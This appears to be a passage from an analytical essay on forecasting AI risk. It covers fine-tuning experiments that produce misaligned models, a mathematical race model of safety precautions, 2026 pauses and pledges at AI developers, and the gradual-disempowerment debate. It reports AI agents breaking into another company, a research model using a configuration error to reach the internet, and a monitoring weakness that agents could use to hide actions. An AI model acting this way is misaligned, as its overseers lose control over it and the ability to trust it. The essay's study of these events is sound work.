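| Sufficiently advanced AI systems will have a drive to acquire resources. | Tendency claim | Arguments about what helps an agent, with serious objections |
| Training on harmful answers in one area pushes models towards harmful answers in others. | Tendency claim | Many comparisons with matched harmless data |
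| If someone fine-tunes GPT-4o on the insecure code as Betley's group did, it will give more misaligned answers than a copy trained on secure code. | Conditional forecast | Other groups have repeated the experiment |
| If someone fine-tunes a model on a new dataset of 1,000 examples, there is a 30% chance that it will flatter users more. | Conditional forecast | Scored forecasts that beat the average somewhat |
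| An AI model released next year will sabotage its users' work. | Unconditional forecast | None of these experiments gives a probability |

The conditional forecasts hold in the laboratory, where researchers choose the data, the settings and the questions. Even there, a forecast about GPT-4o does not carry over to every model, as ten of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models showed in at least one run.

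An unconditional forecast also requires the probability that the conditions occur and the probability of the outcome without them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that harmful examples get into a company's training data, a 40% chance that its model misbehaves in some specified way if they do, and a 5% chance that it misbehaves that way without them. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 16%. Experiments like Betley's mainly help estimate the 40%, and they use smaller and simpler training runs than companies do.

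Forecasting how often a deployed model will give misaligned answers also requires knowing what users will type. When Dubiński's group trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time to questions in the code-like format and less than 0.4% of the time otherwise. If one conversation in a hundred resembled code, the overall rate would be between about 0.2% and 0.6%, and if one in ten did, between 2.2% and 2.6%. Real rates would probably be lower, because the researchers chose their questions to provoke misaligned answers.

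The most useful evidence would be a public record of forecasts about full-scale training runs, including reinforcement learning, made before the runs and scored against the models' behaviour in real use. Chen's group suggest basing such scores on simulated deployment, which would be a step towards this. Companies would also have to record which cues set off bad behaviour and how often users supplied them, since the average rate of bad behaviour for one year's users might not hold for the next year's.

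Even that record would not be enough to work out the 30% in the sum above, because whether harmful examples get into the data depends on how carefully a company checks it. The 40% also changes if somebody stops the run early. People in companies make these decisions, and nobody can forecast them from the dynamics of training.

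## Competitive pressure and safety decisions at AI developers

Competition may affect whether a company checks its training data or stops a training run that is going wrong. Careful work takes time that rivals can use to get ahead. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the competing companies, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI more acute.

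### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) turns this idea into a mathematical model. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so a team can win by being skilful or by being reckless. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

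Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

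*s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least *en*, they take every precaution.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, each team cuts its safety to ½, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Neither gains from this, because each still wins half the time, as it would if both took every precaution. With five teams, the risk is 80%.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2.

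| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information raises the risk of disaster here because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When the teams know their own and each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the second team. It sets its safety level *s* at Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, because if it took more precautions, the second team would have a reason to overtake it by being reckless. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, and one that is 0.8 ahead has a 20% chance.

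More teams usually mean more risk, but not always. When each team knows only its own capability, with *e* at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. So even within the model, a forecaster can't say whether another competitor would raise the risk without knowing how much skill matters compared with recklessness, and that seems very hard to measure for real companies.

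The model also keeps the number of teams and their capabilities fixed. There is one race and one possible disaster, with no smaller accidents beforehand to learn from. Precautions always slow a team down, and there are no governments, customers or employees. Armstrong and his co-authors mention possible refinements, such as different levels of enmity between different teams. Readers in the LessWrong forum discussion *ai arms race* suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that teams may need some safety to build an AI that works at all.

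### A dropped pledge and several pauses

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it dropped this promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy closely resembles the race model, in which the leader's precautions depend on its lead.

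Other decisions went the opposite way. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Reuters reported the same month, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

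OpenAI's training pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this.

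Amodei's September essay called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed, and Elon Musk expressed support. President Trump was sceptical, as was Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use. UA.News reports all four reactions.

Since then, developers have slowed down in some ways and continued in others. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of another outlet's story, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Anthropic released two frontier models that month and raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November.

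On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said that no safety incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to areas such as security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei describes such steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

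Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours. They proposed a limit on how far an AI's abilities may exceed people's, which companies could raise as safety methods improve. OpenAI's researchers also wanted common safety rules for the whole industry, because otherwise cautious companies would lose to rivals that ignored the risks.

### A claim that fits either outcome

The claim that competition tends to erode safety is consistent with all of this. Its supporters can say that competition made Anthropic drop its pledge, and that the incidents at OpenAI were serious enough to offset competition for a while. If Anthropic had kept its pledge, they could have said that it was protecting its reputation.

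The opposite claim fits about as well. Amodei has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes his account of how this works. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Someone who believes in the race to the top can count the pauses as support and blame the dropped pledge on unusually strong commercial pressure. thezvi thinks Anthropic encourages other companies to race to build superintelligence as well as to compete on safety, since it is trying to build superintelligence itself. That may be true, but it doesn't help predict which effect will be stronger.

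Tom's garlic raised the same problem, and he could deal with it by naming the possible obstacles beforehand. People did name some of the causes that could offset competition before the events of 2026:

- **Agreement between rivals.** Armstrong and his co-authors recommended this in 2013, along with building trust and merging teams. Altman and Amodei now agree in public that the industry should slow down, but a joint slowdown might break competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal.
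- **Staff.** Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, listed strikes and people's choice of employer among the ways in which people steer the economy. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, accusing both his employer and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.
- **Regulation.** Kulveit's group expected it to lag behind AI. So did Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026 in which he compared political institutions with Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

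Incidents seem to have had the most direct effect, but the race model includes no accident except the final disaster. Liability is a weaker candidate. Amodei wants any new law to leave companies liable for the harm they cause, but he and OpenAI cited security, not lawsuits, as the reason for their pauses.

Naming these causes is only a start, because nobody said beforehand how serious an incident would have to be to stop a training run, or how long the run would stop. An 11-day pause might mean that OpenAI fixed its problems quickly or that it was in a hurry to catch up with its rivals.

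### Fourteen days or sixty

The most useful contrast so far is within one company, Anthropic. Amodei's November essay describes two waiting periods, both meant to stop AI systems from building better successors too fast for people to keep control. Anthropic has adopted one of them. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it may not use the model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait at least 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for such research.

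Lawson's method would be to ask why Anthropic chose 14 days rather than 60. The company, the date and the people judging the danger are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. An obvious remaining explanation is that Anthropic's rivals don't have to wait when it does. Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic alone waited 60 days, it could lose much of any lead it has.

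There are other possible explanations. Anthropic treats the 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei expects the period may get longer. He may also be asking Congress for more than he expects to get. Some critics suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would burden its competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it in 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. Still, this comparison holds much more constant than a list of pledges and pauses does, and it suggests that competition weakens precautions.

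Comparing companies is less helpful. Google kept releasing models while Anthropic was planning its delay, but the two companies differ in size, other sources of income and attitudes to risk. Comparing OpenAI before and after July mostly shows the effect of the Hugging Face incident.

Share prices give a little evidence about investor pressure. Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei announced the delay, by 16% according to UA.News and by 5% according to a CNBC report cited in *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news article. But a broker had recommended the shares that day, and they had joined a widely followed stock index. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slowdown would suit the developers because each new model costs far more than the one before. If he is right, companies may have a commercial reason to slow down as long as their rivals do too.

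### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit and his colleagues apply the argument from competition to society as a whole. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions depend on people.

A café sells people coffee because they have money, and most of them have it because employers need their work. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments have also needed educated workers, willing taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

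If AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most work, firms that keep people in charge will lose business to firms that don't. As people earn less, companies will have less reason to make what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies will have less reason to listen to its citizens. All of this can happen without anyone planning it and without any AI system seeking power or disobeying its owner.

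"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.) argues that people might be unable to stop companies from replacing them with AI, even if they noticed it happening. They might try to use the government to protect their jobs, but the companies replacing them would be getting richer and could spend the money on influencing politicians and public opinion. Each institution that might correct the others would be getting weaker at the same time. This is the best part of the paper's argument, because it explains why ordinary safeguards might fail even if most people wanted them to work.

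Their claims vary in strength. They say decision-makers will soon face pressure to involve fewer people, which is a claim about a tendency. They also forecast that those who resist will eventually be displaced by those who don't, which needs much more evidence. They say the final outcome, a permanent loss of human influence, "could" happen.

Labour's share of national income is a better early sign than wages, because the theory implies that this share should fall far and not recover. Rising wages would not help to test the theory. In a simplified model that Kulveit's group presents, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

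### Resistance

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit's group counts only feedback that makes the problem worse and omits feedback that would slow it down. He thinks both kinds normally occur when a technology changes society. He makes the same objection to a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses.

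Jedlička gives many examples of people resisting. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. He points out that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, and so may be better at organising than earlier ones. He also cites psychologists' finding that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom often try to get it back.

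Jedlička thinks that the European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, may absorb the shock better than the United States, and that the Chinese government can control how companies use AI. He therefore expects the future to differ between countries.

Jedlička's best argument is about timing. People may act while employers and governments still need them, because they expect AI to make them powerless. He calls such a reaction a "social singularity" if it becomes strong enough to redirect the development of AI, and it could happen before the technology reaches any threshold.

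A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *x* be the share of important decisions that people have handed over to AI, starting at 5%, and suppose that it would grow by 20% a year if nobody resisted. It would then reach 100% in about 17 years. Now suppose that resistance grows as more people are affected, so that the yearly change is

0.2*x* − 0.5*x*²

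The share then stops growing at 40%. Kulveit's group would object that people lose the means to resist as *x* rises. Multiplying the resistance by (1 − *x*), the share of decisions people still make, gives

0.2*x* − 0.5*x*²(1 − *x*)

This is positive at every value of *x* between 0 and 1, so the share keeps growing until people make none of the decisions. But if resistance is twice as strong (1 instead of 0.5), the share stops at about 28%. Whether an opposing mechanism stops the growth therefore depends on how strong the resistance is and how early it comes, and neither side has estimated these.

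Jedlička slightly overstates his case. Kulveit's group does mention strikes, boycotts and regulation, and argues that AI would weaken them. He accepts that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. His mechanisms can also work in either direction. Some people may resent AI systems that tell them what to do, while others grow attached to them, and workers may defend the AI companies their jobs depend on. He also accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before anything interrupted it. He says his framework is not a complete predictive model.

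He is right, though, that anyone who counts only the reinforcing mechanisms will be too confident about the result. In the US debate over AI laws, for example, somebody leaked a draft bill in October that Anthropic was promoting in Congress, which gave the company's critics new arguments. One of its main lobbyists then promised changes, including to the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. This fits Kulveit's picture of companies using their wealth to shape policy, but the leak also forced Anthropic to make some concessions. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that business loses power over an issue as voters start to care about it. If that holds for AI, public resistance may get stronger at the stage when Kulveit's group expects it to weaken.

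### Forecasting from incentives

The argument from incentives now supports a modest forecast. If a precaution slows a developer down and its close rivals don't have to take it, the developer will probably adopt a weaker version than it would accept under a rule that bound them all. Anthropic's policy change in February, its two waiting periods, and OpenAI's worry about cautious companies losing to others are all evidence for this.

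The argument does not support an estimate of the chance of a disaster, or a prediction that a particular company will break a particular promise. Hardly any of the conditions that made climate projections reliable hold here. An incident can affect a company's decisions more than competition does. Nobody knows how to add up the pressures, and companies change their policies within months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what people choose to do. Warnings can also change those choices, and Amodei's warnings about the race are partly meant to persuade Congress to slow it down.

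A public record of safety decisions would help test the forecast. For each decision, it should include the date, the precaution, the delay it would cause, the developer's lead over its nearest rival and any recent incidents. Forecasters could then state in advance what they expect.

Anthropic says it will extend its delay in pretraining if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, which gives us a chance to test whether rivals affect its decision. Suppose a rival releases a stronger model in December. Someone who thinks rivals matter might then give a 30% chance of an extension, while someone who thinks they don't might give 50%. If Anthropic starts pretraining without an extension, the odds that rivals matter go up by a factor of 1.4 (0.7/0.5). That is weak evidence, but ten independent cases with the same result would multiply the odds by about 29.

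Records of safety testing would be even better, since a company tests every model it releases. Amodei wants developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. These evaluators could record how long each round of tests lasted and why managers ended it. A forecaster could predict that a company will test for less time when a rival has released a stronger model in the previous month, and check this by comparing testing times across the company's releases. The evaluators would have to publish the figures for every release.
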